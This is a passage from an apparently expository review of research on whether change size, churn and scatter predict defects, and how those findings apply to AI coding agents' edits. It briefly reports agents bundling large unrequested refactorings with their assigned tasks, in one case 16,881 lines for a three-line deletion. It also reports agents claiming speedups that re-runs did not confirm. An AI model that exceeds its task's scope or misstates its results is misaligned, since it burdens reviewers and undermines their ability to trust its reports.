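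Kondo and Ubayashi studied very small commits in four open-source projects and found that they mostly replace a single name or value and are more likely than other commits to be bug fixes. Fixing a bug was itself a risk factor in four of the six open-source projects that Kamei and colleagues studied. A programmer fixing a bug is working on code that has already gone wrong once, and may not fully understand why.

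Zeng and colleagues describe a one-line defect in Gerrit, a code review tool. A developer replaced a call that fetched all of a repository's references (names that point to commits) with a variable that seemed to hold the same list but sometimes held only part of it. Nobody noticed for two years, and the fix was to change the line back. Any ranking by size would have put this commit near the bottom, and a careful reviewer could easily have missed the problem too, because the diff doesn't show that the two lists can differ.

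### Size against code structure at Prime Video

A recent study at Amazon's Prime Video found change size much less useful as a signal of risk. Prime Video stops all software deployments during big live broadcasts, although only about 5% of its commits lead to incidents. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) wanted to let the safe commits through and flag the rest for a person to check.

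Kurup and colleagues took their labels from incident reports rather than from SZZ. After an incident, engineers at Amazon must write a report that explains the cause and links the responsible commits. From 377 reports of incidents caused by changes, the researchers kept only commits with a high-confidence link, which left 149 risky commits. They added 2,831 other commits to preserve the 5% base rate, for a total of 2,980.

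They described each commit with 28 measures in three groups. The volume measures were the numbers of lines added, deleted and modified, separate blocks changed, and files. The structure measures covered the code in the edited files, such as its length, how deeply its conditions and loops were nested, and how many classes and methods it had. The remaining measures covered the type of change and violations of coding style. They trained an XGBoost model, which combines many small decision trees, and then retrained it with different groups left out. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one score, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only when both are high.

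| Measures used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 0.926 | 0.788 | 0.846 |
| All except volume | 0.888 | 0.822 | 0.848 |
| All except structure | 0.873 | 0.736 | 0.781 |
| All except type and style | 0.931 | 0.762 | 0.832 |
| Structure only | 0.853 | 0.778 | 0.809 |
| Type and style only | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.743 |
| Volume only | 0.541 | 0.608 | 0.565 |

Volume was by far the weakest group, and dropping it from the full model made no real difference. Kurup and colleagues concluded that structural complexity drives the risk and that raw volume is a noisy substitute for it.

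Even so, volume alone did much better than chance. If its precision and recall held across all 2,980 commits, it would flag about 168 and catch 91 of the 149 risky ones. Choosing 168 commits at random would catch about 8. The full model would flag about 127 and catch 117.

The table also shows that volume helped when added to either of the other groups alone. It raised F1 from 0.809 to 0.832 when added to structure, and from 0.743 to 0.781 when added to type and style. It added nothing when both groups were already present. This suggests that volume overlaps with the other measures, perhaps because big commits tend to involve long, complicated files and break more style rules.

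But none of these small differences is reliable. Kurup and colleagues used 10-fold cross-validation, which splits the commits into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. Each part had only about 15 risky commits, so missing one more lowers recall in that part by nearly 7 percentage points. The full model's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.07 across the parts. The gap between 0.565 and 0.809 is probably too big to be noise, but the differences of 0.02 to 0.04 could easily be. Kurup and colleagues kept the volume measures in their final model because they didn't expect a gain of 0.002 to hold up elsewhere.

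The study averaged each commit's measurements across the files it touched, which put volume at a disadvantage because a large commit spread over many files could look tiny. The running example changes 150 lines across three files, so its average is 50 lines, the same as for a 50-line edit to a single file. The study therefore didn't test diff size, which is the total for the whole change. It also used a language model to extract the line counts, although Git can supply exact ones. In a check on 60 samples, the language model's measurements had a correlation of 0.73 with those from conventional scripts, averaged over the measures.

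Cross-validation may also have favoured the structure measures. It mixes commits from different dates, so a model can train on March and May and then be tested on April. The structure measures describe the edited file, which changes little from one commit to the next. If several risky commits touched the same file within a few weeks, the model could learn to identify that file by its length and number of methods, and label a test commit as risky because it had trained on other risky commits to the same file. Lines added vary more between commits, so they are less useful for identifying a file. The 149 risky commits came from 100 code reviews, so at least some belonged to the same piece of work. The paper's discussion section describes the 0.926 precision as a result on "held-out 2024 production data", but it is the cross-validation average.

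The results of Zeng and colleagues suggest how much the method of testing can matter. When they cross-validated within their training data, the model with all 14 measures averaged 0.721 and the line count averaged 0.724. On later commits, the 14 measures fell to 0.673 while the line count stayed at 0.725. The two tests used different commits, so the method of testing may not explain the whole drop. Still, a model with many inputs can more easily fit patterns specific to one period, and models of this kind also tend to become less accurate as a project changes. Kurup and colleagues list two tests as future work: a split by date, and a trial during live events in which the model makes predictions without affecting deployments. Until those tests are done, the Prime Video results are a good reason to measure code structure as well as size, but weak evidence that size can be ignored.

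### Why the ranking can reverse

So far, "risky" has meant likely to contain a defect. But reading a large change also takes longer, and a team with limited time might find more defects by reading many small changes instead. To account for this, Kamei and colleagues ran a second evaluation that treated the number of changed lines as the cost of a review. They gave reviewers a budget of 20% of all the lines changed in a project, and counted how many of the defect-inducing changes they would reach. (Researchers call this effort-aware evaluation.)

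Reading changes in order of predicted risk reached only 5% of the defect-inducing changes in the open-source projects and 8% in the commercial ones, while reading them in random order would have reached 20%. The changes ranked riskiest were mostly so large that a few of them used up the whole budget.

Kamei and colleagues then trained a model to predict risk per line. For each past change $x$, its target was

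$$R_d(x) = \frac{Y(x)}{\text{Effort}(x)}$$

where $Y(x)$ is 1 if the change was defect-inducing and 0 if not, and $\text{Effort}(x)$ is the number of lines changed. With the same budget, this ranking reached 28% of the defect-inducing changes in the open-source projects, 43% in the commercial ones and 35% overall. Some measures switched direction. In the commercial projects, touching more files raised the predicted risk of a change but lowered the predicted risk per line.

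To see how that can happen, suppose the 150-line edit from the running example has a 30% chance of containing a defect and a 10-line edit has a 6% chance. These percentages are invented, but they fit the general pattern in the studies above.

| | 150-line edit | 10-line edit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a defect | 30% | 6% |
| Chance per 100 lines read | 20% | 60% |
| Edits a reviewer can read with a 150-line budget | 1 | 15 |
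| Expected number of defective edits among them | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Which edits to review depends on whether the reviewer is limited by the number of edits or the number of lines. A reviewer who can look at only one edit should choose the large one, because it is five times as likely to contain a defect as a 10-line edit. A reviewer who has time for 150 lines and a long queue of 10-line edits should read fifteen of those instead, because on average they will include three times as many defective edits as the single large one would.

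In *Effort-aware just-in-time defect prediction* (2016), Yang and colleagues took this reasoning further. They sorted changes by a single measure, smallest value first, without training a model. They tried 12 of the 14 measures, leaving out lines added and lines deleted. One of the best rankings started with the changes to the smallest files. *Revisiting supervised and unsupervised models for effort-aware just-in-time defect prediction* (Huang, Xia and Lo, 2018) summarises the result as 12% to 27% more defective changes found than with the trained model of Kamei and colleagues, for the same reading effort. This is only indirect evidence about small changes, because the ranking used file size rather than diff size. According to Zeng and colleagues, a 2017 study by Liu and colleagues found that churn also works well in effort-aware prediction.

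Fu and Menzies (2017), in *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction*, reran the analysis on the six open-source projects and reproduced the main result. With 20% of the effort, sorting by file size found 43% of the defect-inducing changes on average, against 32% for the trained model. Yang and colleagues had pooled the projects, but when Fu and Menzies examined each project separately, about half of the 12 rankings did worse than the best trained model. A team couldn't know which rankings to avoid without labelled data from its own project. Fu and Menzies therefore used past data to choose one ranking for each project, and this method found 42% of the defect-inducing changes.

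The sorted lists also had low precision. The best of the 12 rankings averaged 21%, compared with 46% for a random forest, a trained model. On average, about 21% of all changes in the six projects induced defects, so changes near the top of the lists were hardly more likely to induce defects than changes picked at random. The lists did well because they fit more changes into the budget. To find 43% of the defect-inducing changes at that precision, reviewers would have to open roughly 43% of all changes, even though they would read only 20% of the lines.

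Whether that is a bargain depends on what it costs to open a change. A reviewer has to find out what each one is for and look at the surrounding code, however short the diff is. Suppose this takes as long as reading $c$ lines. In the example, the two edits offer equal value when

$$\frac{0.30}{150 + c} = \frac{0.06}{10 + c}$$

which gives $c = 25$. If getting oriented takes longer than reading 25 lines, the large edit is the better use of time again. I suspect that it often does, particularly for agent edits, where the reviewer may have had no part in the work and can't ask the author over lunch. None of the effort-aware results above include this cost, so they probably overstate the case for reading small changes first.

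### What a line count measures

It might seem that the lines in small changes must be more dangerous than those in large ones. They could be, but the numbers don't require it. Imagine that making any change at all carries a risk $a$, for instance because the programmer has misunderstood the problem, and that each line adds its own small risk $q$. A change of $n$ lines then contains at least one defect with probability

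$$P(n) = 1 - (1 - a)(1 - q)^n$$

With $a = 3.8\%$ and $q = 0.21\%$, the probability is about 4% for one line, 6% for 10 lines and 30% for 150 lines. These match the upper bound from Purushothaman and Perry and the two invented edits. Every line is equally dangerous in this model, yet the risk divided by the number of lines falls from 4% to 0.2% as the change grows, mostly because a large change spreads the fixed risk over more lines. A small part of the fall occurs because the studies count a change with several defects only once.

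The model is oversimplified, but it explains how a line count can predict defects so well without any information about the code itself. Each line is another opportunity for a mistake, and diff size mostly counts these opportunities. The probability of a mistake on a particular line depends on other things, such as how complicated the code is and how well the author understands it. In the running example, $q$ is close to zero if the 150 lines are translated menu text, but it could be many times the average if they rewrite the code that checks passwords, where an error would also do more harm.

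Most of this research doesn't account for how much harm a defect causes. Kamei and colleagues gave every defect the same weight because the severity ratings in bug trackers are unreliable. Bug-based measures also may not transfer well to security. *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) cites Lomio and colleagues' conclusion that methods for predicting bugs in commits weren't yet practical for predicting vulnerabilities. Kato and Shirai's own study tried to predict the days on which someone introduced a vulnerability into one of 15 open-source projects. It combined measures of the code changes with data from fuzzing, a form of testing that feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to see whether it crashes. The most important predictors were measures of coverage, meaning how much of the code the tests had run, and those specific to newly changed code ranked first. A team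 could compute similar measures for an agent's edit, which would help distinguish a thoroughly tested 150-line change from one of the same size that has never been run.

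## How widely a change is scattered

Two edits of the same size can be very different to write and review. One might change 150 lines in a single file, while the other changes a few lines in each of forty files that different people maintain. Measures of change scatter are meant to capture that difference.

### Files, directories and entropy

The simplest measures count the files, directories and subsystems that a change touches. A subsystem is a distinct part of a program. Researchers usually identify subsystems from the directory structure, but they don't all define them the same way. Hassan (2009), in *Predicting Faults Using the Complexity of Code Changes*, treats each low-level directory as a subsystem.

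A file count says nothing about how the changed lines are distributed. An edit with 50 lines in each of three files has the same count as one with 148 lines in one file and a single line in each of two others. Entropy, a measure from information theory, tells them apart:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is file $k$'s share of the changed lines. Entropy is zero when every changed line is in one file. For a change to $n$ files, the maximum is $\log_2 n$, which it reaches when all the shares are equal. The running example changes 100, 40 and 10 lines in its three files, so

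$$H = -\left(\tfrac{100}{150}\log_2\tfrac{100}{150} + \tfrac{40}{150}\log_2\tfrac{40}{150} + \tfrac{10}{150}\log_2\tfrac{10}{150}\right) \approx 1.16 \text{ bits}$$

The even edit has an entropy of 1.58 bits and the lopsided one about 0.12.

Dividing by the maximum puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. For the running example this gives 1.16 / log₂ 3, or 0.73. But the score no longer reflects the number of files changed, so changing one line in each of two files scores 1, the same as changing one line in each of 150. Hassan divides by the logarithm of the number of files in the system, or of the number of recently modified files. The component in the running example has 20 files, which would make the score 1.16 / log₂ 20, or 0.27. A team that uses a threshold from a study therefore needs to use the same denominator as the study.

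### Does change entropy predict faults?

Hassan argues that programmers introduce faults when they misunderstand the current state of the code. A programmer who changed a dozen files to add a feature may forget half of them, and colleagues will find the change harder to follow. Hassan cites a study of a large telephone system in which over 35% of faults came from problems such as poor coordination and a lack of awareness or system knowledge. A scattered change is also easier to leave incomplete, because if a function called in twelve files needs a new argument, someone has to find all twelve.

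Hassan tested the idea on the histories of six open-source systems: NetBSD, FreeBSD, OpenBSD, Postgres, KDE and KOffice. Each entropy value covered a burst of development rather than a single change, and bursts were separated by at least an hour without changes. A file's score was the total entropy of the bursts in which it was modified, and a subsystem's score was the sum of its files' scores. Hassan used the scores from each project's second and third years to predict faults in the fourth and fifth.

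The best version gave less weight to older bursts. Its squared prediction error was 18% to 42% lower than a model using the number of earlier modifications, with an average reduction of 32%. It also beat a stronger baseline, the number of past faults, by 15% to 38% on four systems, but was not significantly better on the other two.

Some of that gain may not come from scatter. The competing models counted old and recent events equally, although Graves and colleagues found that recent changes matter more. Without its discount for age, the better entropy model still beat the modification count on five of the six systems, by 13% to 37%, but it beat past faults significantly on only one. Adding up entropy over bursts also gives a high score to any file that people change often, even if each change is focused. Di Nucci, Palomba and colleagues compared an entropy model with a plain count of changes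 in *A Developer Centered Bug Prediction Model* and found that the two overlapped by almost 84%.

Entropy did much worse in the comparison of 25 predictors by D'Ambros and colleagues. Its five versions had average ranks between 17 and 21 at telling defective Java classes from clean ones, while lines of code alone averaged about 17. The basic version beat a simple count of revisions on only two of the five systems. Results also varied a lot between systems. Basic entropy scored 0.780 on Lucene, against 0.636 for lines of code, but 0.638 on Mylyn, against 0.823. *An Extensive Comparison of Bug Prediction Approaches*, an earlier study of the same systems by D'Ambros, Lanza and Robbes, found that the defect ranking from basic entropy correlated with the true ranking at 0.53 on Equinox and roughly zero on Mylyn.

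Most of the differences in average rank weren't statistically significant, and predicting faults in single classes is a different task from predicting them in whole directories. Still, entropy seems to predict faults on some projects but not on others. Hassan also doesn't claim that scatter causes faults. Scattered changes are both a result and a cause of complicated code, so it is hard to say which comes first.

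### Distance and subject matter

Entropy is the same whether three files sit in one folder or belong to the user interface, the database and the billing system. Di Nucci and colleagues proposed two measures that take this into account. Both apply to the set $C$ of classes that one developer changes during a period:

$$\text{structural scattering} = |C| \times \text{average distance between pairs}$$

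$$\text{semantic scattering} = \frac{|C|}{\text{average textual similarity of pairs}}$$

The distance between two classes is the number of packages (folders of related classes) one must pass through to get from one to the other. In one example from the build tool Ant, a developer changed four classes whose six pairwise distances were 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3. The average is 1.67, so structural scattering is 4 × 1.67, or about 6.7. In another example, a developer changed three classes in the same package, so structural scattering was zero. But the classes shared little vocabulary, with an average similarity of about 0.12, and semantic scattering was 24.

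On 26 Apache projects, a model using both measures had an average F1 about 10 percentage points higher than one using change entropy, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The advantage over a model based on code size and structure was larger, at 29 points.

These results reflect developers' divided attention more than the breadth of individual changes. A class's score adds up the scattering of every developer who worked on it, including their work elsewhere. In Xerces-J, an XML parser, the model correctly singled out a class that had been modified only twice in three months, because the two developers responsible had been working all over the system. A reviewer would have seen nothing scattered in either diff.

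### What scatter adds once size is known

Large changes usually touch more files, so scatter could predict defects only because it tracks size. The evidence on single changes is mixed. In the regressions of Kamei and colleagues, which also included lines added, changes that modified more files had a higher defect risk. But in a later test by Zeng and colleagues, lines added alone predicted defects better than Kamei's full set of 14 measures, four of which describe scatter. So scatter may carry some extra information, but adding it to a model along with many other measures doesn't reliably improve predictions.

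Di Nucci and colleagues report that structural scattering is largely separate from their other predictors, including lines of code. This doesn't establish that scattering adds information beyond change size, because their line count measures the length of the class, not the size of the change. Two measures can also be statistically separate without both being useful. A better test would compare changes of similar size and check whether the more scattered ones cause more defects.

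### A rename and a permission check

Suppose an agent renames a function that appears once in each of 150 files. A second agent deletes one line that checks whether a user may download customer records.

| | Rename | Deleted permission check |
|---|---|---|
| Diff size | 300 | 1 |
| Files touched | 150 | 1 |
| Entropy | 7.23 bits | 0 bits |
| Entropy / maximum | 1 | 0 |

(The rename's diff size counts each modified line twice. For one file the maximum entropy is itself zero, so the last ratio is 0/0, and the usual convention is to call it 0.)

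Every measure in the table wrongly ranks the rename as riskier than the deleted check. Deleting the check could expose every customer's data. The rename repeats one decision 150 times, and in many languages the compiler will report any place the agent missed.

Hassan avoided part of this problem by leaving out bookkeeping changes similar to the rename, such as re-indenting the code or updating the copyright notice in every file. A team that applies the entropy formula to an agent's edits without a similar filter is using a measure that Hassan didn't test.

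The rename also reveals a problem with the argument about incomplete changes. If the agent misses one file, the edit is broken, but it touches 149 files instead of 150, and its entropy falls from 7.23 to 7.22 bits. Scatter measures count only the places a programmer changed, so they leave out the forgotten places that make an incomplete change dangerous. A reviewer can still treat high scatter as a warning that there were many places to forget. But between two attempts at the same task, the less scattered one may be incomplete, and a limit on scatter would favour it.

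### Tangled changes

A change can also be scattered because it does several unrelated things. Herzig and Zeller (2013) call this a tangled change in *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes*. In their example, a developer fixes a bug, adds a feature and cleans up some code, then commits all three together.

Herzig and Zeller examined more than 7,000 changes in five open-source Java projects and found that between 7% and 20% of the bug fixes in each project were tangled. These are minimum figures, because outsiders often can't tell what a change was for. Of 3,047 bug fixes, they judged 298 to be tangled and 251 to have a single purpose, and left 2,498 undecided. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 92%. Of the fixes they could classify, 54% were tangled, but these fixes may not be typical, since a commit message that mentions two bugs makes a tangled change easy to recognise.

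Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020), in *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, had four people label every changed line in 3,498 bug-fixing commits. Only 17% to 32% of the changes modified source code to fix the bug. In production code (the program without its tests and documentation), the share was 66% to 87%. Much of what surrounds a fix is therefore there for good reason. If the three files in the running example are a piece of code, its test and its manual page, the edit has one purpose, and a scatter measure that includes all three penalises the agent for writing the test.

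Tangling distorts defect data because researchers usually count a bug against every file that its fix touched. Herzig and Zeller used an algorithm to separate the changes they had identified as tangled, then recounted the bugs. On average, at least 16.6% of files had the wrong number of bugs, and between 6% and 50% of the files ranked as most defect-prone didn't belong in that group. The corrected counts are also estimates, since the algorithm grouped only about 80% of the edits correctly when separating two tasks, and 58% when separating four.

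The effect of tangled changes on bug prediction depends on what a model predicts. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2015), in *The impact of tangled code changes on defect prediction models*, found no significant effect on models that predict only whether a file has any bugs. Models that predict a file's bug likelihood became more accurate after untangling, with a median improvement of 16.4%.

Tangling might also create some of the correlation between scatter and faults. Hassan counted faults by searching commit messages for fixes, so one bundled commit with "fix" in its message could add a fault to every directory it touched. Directories that are often included in wide commits would then have both high entropy and inflated fault counts. Nobody seems to have measured this effect.

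### Difficult or bundled?

A high scatter score can mean that the task required changes in many places or that the author added unrelated work. If the task required all of those changes, they need reviewers who know each affected part, and someone should look for places the author missed. Splitting such a change could make things worse, since no reviewer would then see the whole. If the author added unrelated work, they should move it to a separate change or remove what nobody asked for.

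Agents do bundle unrequested changes with the work they were asked to do. In an extreme case from *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent asked to remove three lines of dead code changed 16,881 lines across 89 files. In their sample of 3,691 agent patches for Java projects, 21% contained refactoring that the task hadn't called for, compared with 37% of human patches, though the models behind the agent patches are now old. Patches with such refactoring were less likely to compile, but Tian and colleagues found no significant link with whether they solved the problem.

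One way to tell the two cases apart is to try splitting the change. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three edits. The first adjusts how much a program logs, the second replaces the only entry in a list of storage systems, and the third changes the default to the new entry. The logging edit can be applied alone, but the other two have to be applied together, because with only one of them the program looks up an entry that doesn't exist and crashes.

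The RucTangle tool asks an agent to group edits by purpose, then checks that the project's tests still load after each commit. If they don't, it reorders or regroups the commits, and merges them as a last resort. It found a commit sequence that passed these checks for all 131 large agent patches tested, while 21% to 37% of the sequences from four other methods contained at least one broken version. Passing is a fairly weak sign that the commits are independent, because tests can load and still fail.

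Splitting a tangled change into separate commits seems to help whoever works on the code next. Jiang and colleagues cite a controlled study by Tao and Kim in which people answered review questions more accurately when they saw a tangled change as separate groups. They also gave two agents patches that had broken existing tests. With RucTangle's commits, the success rate rose from 26.9% to 31.3% for one agent and from 30.8% to 36.0% for the other. But the agents also received the name of a suspect commit, which RucTangle had found by running the failing tests at different points in the sequence. Commits from two other untangling methods, without this hint, produced much smaller gains.

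### Finer measures

Agent edits usually come with a written task description, so a team could count only the changed files that seem unrelated to it. A simple way to start would be to compare the vocabulary of the task and the file, much as semantic scattering compares two classes. But this would raise false alarms, because a request to "make checkout faster" may legitimately require editing a database file that never mentions checkout.

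Reviewers can also use the project's history. In one of their experiments, Herzig and Zeller treated two files as coupled if they had changed together at least three times, and in at least 70% of the earlier changes that touched either one. An edit that combines files with no such history is worth questioning. The same records can help reviewers spot omissions, which scatter can't detect. If two files have nearly always changed together and an agent edits only one, the reviewer can ask about the other. However, new files have no history, and past tangled commits make unrelated files look coupled.

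Herzig and colleagues also used the distance between packages, the chain of calls between two pieces of code, and whether both pieces use the same variable. No single signal worked everywhere, so they combined the signals. These were built to separate tangled work, and whether they predict harmful edits is untested.

None of this would help with the rename, which changes many files that rarely change together. A better solution is to repeat the rename with an automatic renaming tool and compare the results. If they match exactly, the reviewer only needs to check the decision to rename, rather than all 150 files.

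Catching the deleted permission check requires a different kind of rule, because neither the size nor the spread of that change is unusual. A team can list protected paths, such as the folders for login, payments and deployment, and flag any edit to them, even of one line. That works only if the sensitive code is in those folders, and the deleted line might well have been in an ordinary file for exporting spreadsheets.

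## Whether the findings carry over to code written by agents

Almost all the evidence so far comes from changes that people wrote. A team that uses it to justify flagging agent edits by size, churn or scatter relies on four premises:

1. These measures track defects in human changes.
2. Whatever makes them do so is also at work when agents write the code.
3. The defects that researchers counted resemble the harms the team fears.
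4. Flagging catches enough harmful edits to repay the reviewers' time.

Studies of human programmers support the first premise fairly well for change size but less consistently for scatter. The fourth premise depends mostly on the base rate and how long reviews take. Agents raise new doubts about causes and harms because they may make mistakes for different reasons than people do and cause different kinds of damage.

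### Why agents might be different

A person who writes a 500-line change has probably worked on it for days, felt tired or rushed for part of that time, and edited files they don't know well. Any of these could explain why long human changes contain more defects. An agent doesn't get tired, and it can write 500 lines in minutes. The length of an agent's change is also weaker evidence that the task was hard. People rarely write 500 lines to solve an easy problem, but an agent may, because the extra lines take so little time.

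Agents also fail for reasons that have little to do with the size of the change. An agent may lack information about a decision the team made in a meeting, or about a colleague's pull request that already fixes the bug. Missing information like this can ruin a five-line change as easily as a 500-line one.

The effect on a size flag could be large. In the simple model $P(n) = 1 - (1 - a)(1 - q)^n$, $a$ is the risk of misunderstanding the task and $q$ is the risk that each line adds. The table compares the earlier human example with an invented agent that misunderstands more tasks but makes fewer slips per line.

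| | Risk at 10 lines | Risk at 150 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Human example: $a = 3.8\%$, $q = 0.21\%$ | 6% | 30% |
| Invented agent: $a = 15\%$, $q = 0.05\%$ | 15% | 21% |

The large edit is five times as risky as the small one in the human example, but only 1.4 times as risky in the agent example. Flagging large edits would still pick out the riskier group, but it would miss many more of the harmful edits than in the human example.

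There are also reasons to expect the pattern found in human-written code to hold for agents. Each additional line is another opportunity for a mistake, whoever writes it. Some of the effect of change size in human-written code may also come from reviewers skimming long diffs and missing defects, and they probably skim a long diff from an agent at least as readily as one from a colleague.

In the available data, agents' pull requests haven't been consistently longer than people's. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) reports medians of 90 changed lines for agents and 88 for humans. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared merged pull requests from the same Python projects and found that Claude Code and Devin changed more lines than humans did, while Copilot changed fewer. The gap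 may be wider for single commits. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) reports a median of 52 added lines for the agent OpenHands and 28 for humans, though from only 41 and 58 commits. A threshold based on human changes would therefore flag quite different shares of different agents' edits.

A size flag works for agent code only if larger agent edits are worse than smaller ones. Many studies compare agents with humans instead, which doesn't test this. Suppose 10% of agent edits are harmful at every size, against 5% of human edits. Agents would then deserve twice as much scrutiny, but sorting their edits by size wouldn't help find the harmful ones. Agents could also be as reliable as people on average but much worse on large edits, in which case a size flag would help.

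Most of the studies below use AIDev, a public dataset of agent pull requests on GitHub, so they often describe the same projects. Most of those pull requests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents may behave differently.

### Rejected pull requests

Merge decisions are the easiest outcome to collect. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* found that unmerged agent pull requests were only slightly larger than merged ones. If you pick one of each at random, the unmerged one has more changed lines about 58% of the time and more changed files about 55%. For comparison, Zeng and colleagues' results imply that a defect-inducing human commit has more added lines than a clean one about 72% of the time.

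The paper also reports that each extra line lowers the odds of a merge by about 1%. That appears to be a rounding error, because a 150-line edit would then have less than a quarter of the odds of an empty one. The regression coefficient implies a fall of about 0.3% per 1,000 lines. Even the corrected figure may understate the effect of size. The model uses raw line counts, so a few enormous pull requests strongly influence the result. It also includes the number of failed automated checks, each of which lowers the odds by about 15%. If large edits fail more checks, the model will attribute part of the effect of size to those failures.

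Pham and Ghaleb modelled merging with different measures. Each additional commit lowered the odds of merging by about 5%, while the numbers of files and directories had no significant effect. They left out line counts, so their result covers how scattered a change is but not how large it is.

The commit result may come from differences between agents, which the model didn't include. The next table combines merge rates from *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* with commit counts for merged pull requests from *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026). The commit counts cover a smaller set of popular projects.

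| Agent | Share merged | Median commits per merged pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 83% | 1 |
| Cursor | 65% | 2 |
| Claude Code | 59% | 2.5 |
| Devin | 54% | 3 |
| Copilot | 43% | 4 |

The two columns rank the agents in exactly opposite order. Across all the agents, more commits would therefore predict rejection even if each agent's ten-commit pull requests were accepted as often as its one-commit ones. The agents also work differently. A developer using Codex usually reviews the result before opening the pull request, so much of the trial and error may never appear as commits.

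A rejected change isn't necessarily harmful. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* examined 562 rejected pull requests by hand. Nobody had meaningfully engaged with 228 of them before they closed, and 142 duplicated other work. Faulty code was the main reason for only 133 rejections, and 99 of those pull requests had failed automated builds or tests. One maintainer turned down a pull request because it was "a LOT to review" and asked for smaller ones. When reviewers reject changes for being large, size will predict rejection even if the code is fine.

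In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) examined 306 rejected bug fixes by four agents. About half had no clear reason for rejection, and the most common stated reason was inactivity (53 cases). Only 17 were closed because the fix was incorrect or incomplete.

In their data, fixes that failed on technical grounds, nearly always in automated checks, had a median of 293 changed lines. Those with a problem in the implementation, such as a wrong approach or a misread requirement, had a median of 103. This is consistent with longer edits containing more slips and misunderstandings happening at any length. But the two groups have only 22 and 31 cases, and the automated checks would have caught many of the slips without a size flag.

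Harmful changes also get merged. *Merged, Not Measured* re-ran 30 merged pull requests in which agents claimed to have made a program faster. Nine produced no significant gain or made the program slower, and 14 changed its behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover. Whether maintainers accepted agents' performance fixes depended largely on the project. Projects that had previously merged a larger share of other agent pull requests accepted more of these fixes, with the acceptance rate rising from 33% to 84%. The share of deleted lines was the only property of the patch still associated with acceptance in comparisons of fixes by the same agent or within the same repository. The median project would learn little about harm from its own merge decisions.

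### Fixes after the merge

Whether the code later needed repair is a better measure of harm. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed 4,505 merged agent pull requests for 30 days. They looked for later pull requests that fixed a bug and edited at least one of the same files, excluding files that change constantly, such as changelogs. A language model then judged whether each candidate repaired the specific change or only touched the same code. In a check against human labels, 90% of the repairs it identified were real. Of the agent pull requests, 22.9% had a candidate fix and 4.5% had one that the model judged to be a repair.

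Compared with human pull requests in the same repositories and period, those of agents had 1.62 times the odds of a verified fix. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also compared agent pull requests with one another, which is closer to what a flag needs. For pull request $i$ in repository $r$, they fitted

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{fix}_{ri}) = \alpha_r + \beta \log_{10}(1 + s_{ri}) + \gamma \log_{10}(1 + f_{ri})$$

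where $s$ is the measure they were testing and $f$ is the number of files changed. The term $\alpha_r$ gives each repository its own base rate, so the model only compares pull requests within a repository. They tested four measures, one at a time:

| Measure | All repositories pooled | Within a repository: odds of a fix at ten times the value |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | no significant difference | 6.1 times |
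| Review items | slightly fewer before a fix | 2.4 times |
| Lines changed after the first push | no significant difference | 1.3 times |
| Time under review | slightly shorter before a fix | no significant effect |

Because the formula adds 1 before taking the logarithm, an edit with 19 commits counts as having "ten times the commits" of an edit with one. If a one-commit edit had a 4.5% chance of needing a fix, the model would predict about 7.5% for a three-commit edit and about 22% for a 19-commit edit.

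The commit effect may disappear in the pooled data because the agents differ in both fix rate and number of commits. Codex had the highest rate of verified fixes of the five agents, at 5.5%, and its typical merged pull request had a single commit. Copilot had a rate of 3.5% and a median of four commits. Pooling them makes pull requests with few commits look worse than they are. Repositories also differ in how often people make fixes and in how they use commits.

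Even within a repository, the number of commits doesn't measure the size of an edit. An agent can add 2,000 lines in one commit or use twenty commits to fix twenty typos. Many commits probably mean that the first attempt failed or that reviewers kept asking for changes, so the count is more a sign of trouble than of size. The third measure in the table does count lines, but only those changed after the agent first submitted its work, so a 2,000-line pull request that nobody revised would score zero.

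The study therefore supports paying attention to edits that took many attempts, but it doesn't test diff size. It doesn't test scatter either, because it uses the file count only as a control and doesn't report its effect. Replacing $s$ with total lines added would test size directly. The file count would need to stay in the model because a fix only counts if it shares a file with the original edit, so an edit to forty files has more chances of a match than an edit to one.

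### Bug tracing and reverts

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues applied SZZ, which traces bug fixes back to the commits that introduced the bugs, to 2,275 merged agent pull requests and the same number of human ones. They divided each repository's period of agent use into quarters and matched the two groups by repository and quarter. In every quarter, a smaller share of agent pull requests than human ones contained a defect-inducing commit. The difference was statistically significant only in the last quarter, and it was tiny even then.

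The labels are too noisy for this to be strong evidence that agents are as safe as people. In an earlier test on other projects, the bug-tracing tool had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.67. If about six in ten of the commits it flags did not introduce a bug, and such errors are equally common in both groups, a real difference between agents and humans will look much smaller than it is. The share of agent pull requests with a traced bug also fell between the second and third quarters. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that agents and reviewers may have improved, but people had also had less time to find bugs in the later code.

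The same data could help show whether larger agent pull requests have more bugs, since each pull request has both a line count and a bug label. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared agents with humans on each measure separately but didn't report how the two were related among agent pull requests. SZZ would be a poor way to test this, because it is biased toward tracing bugs to large changes.

Khosravani and Mockus got a more favourable result for agents with a cruder method. For each bug fix by a human, they checked whether an agent had made the previous commit to the same file. They divided the share of fixes that followed an agent's commit by the agent's share of all commits in the project. A ratio of 1 would mean that agent commits precede fixes as often as chance predicts. The ratios were 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider.

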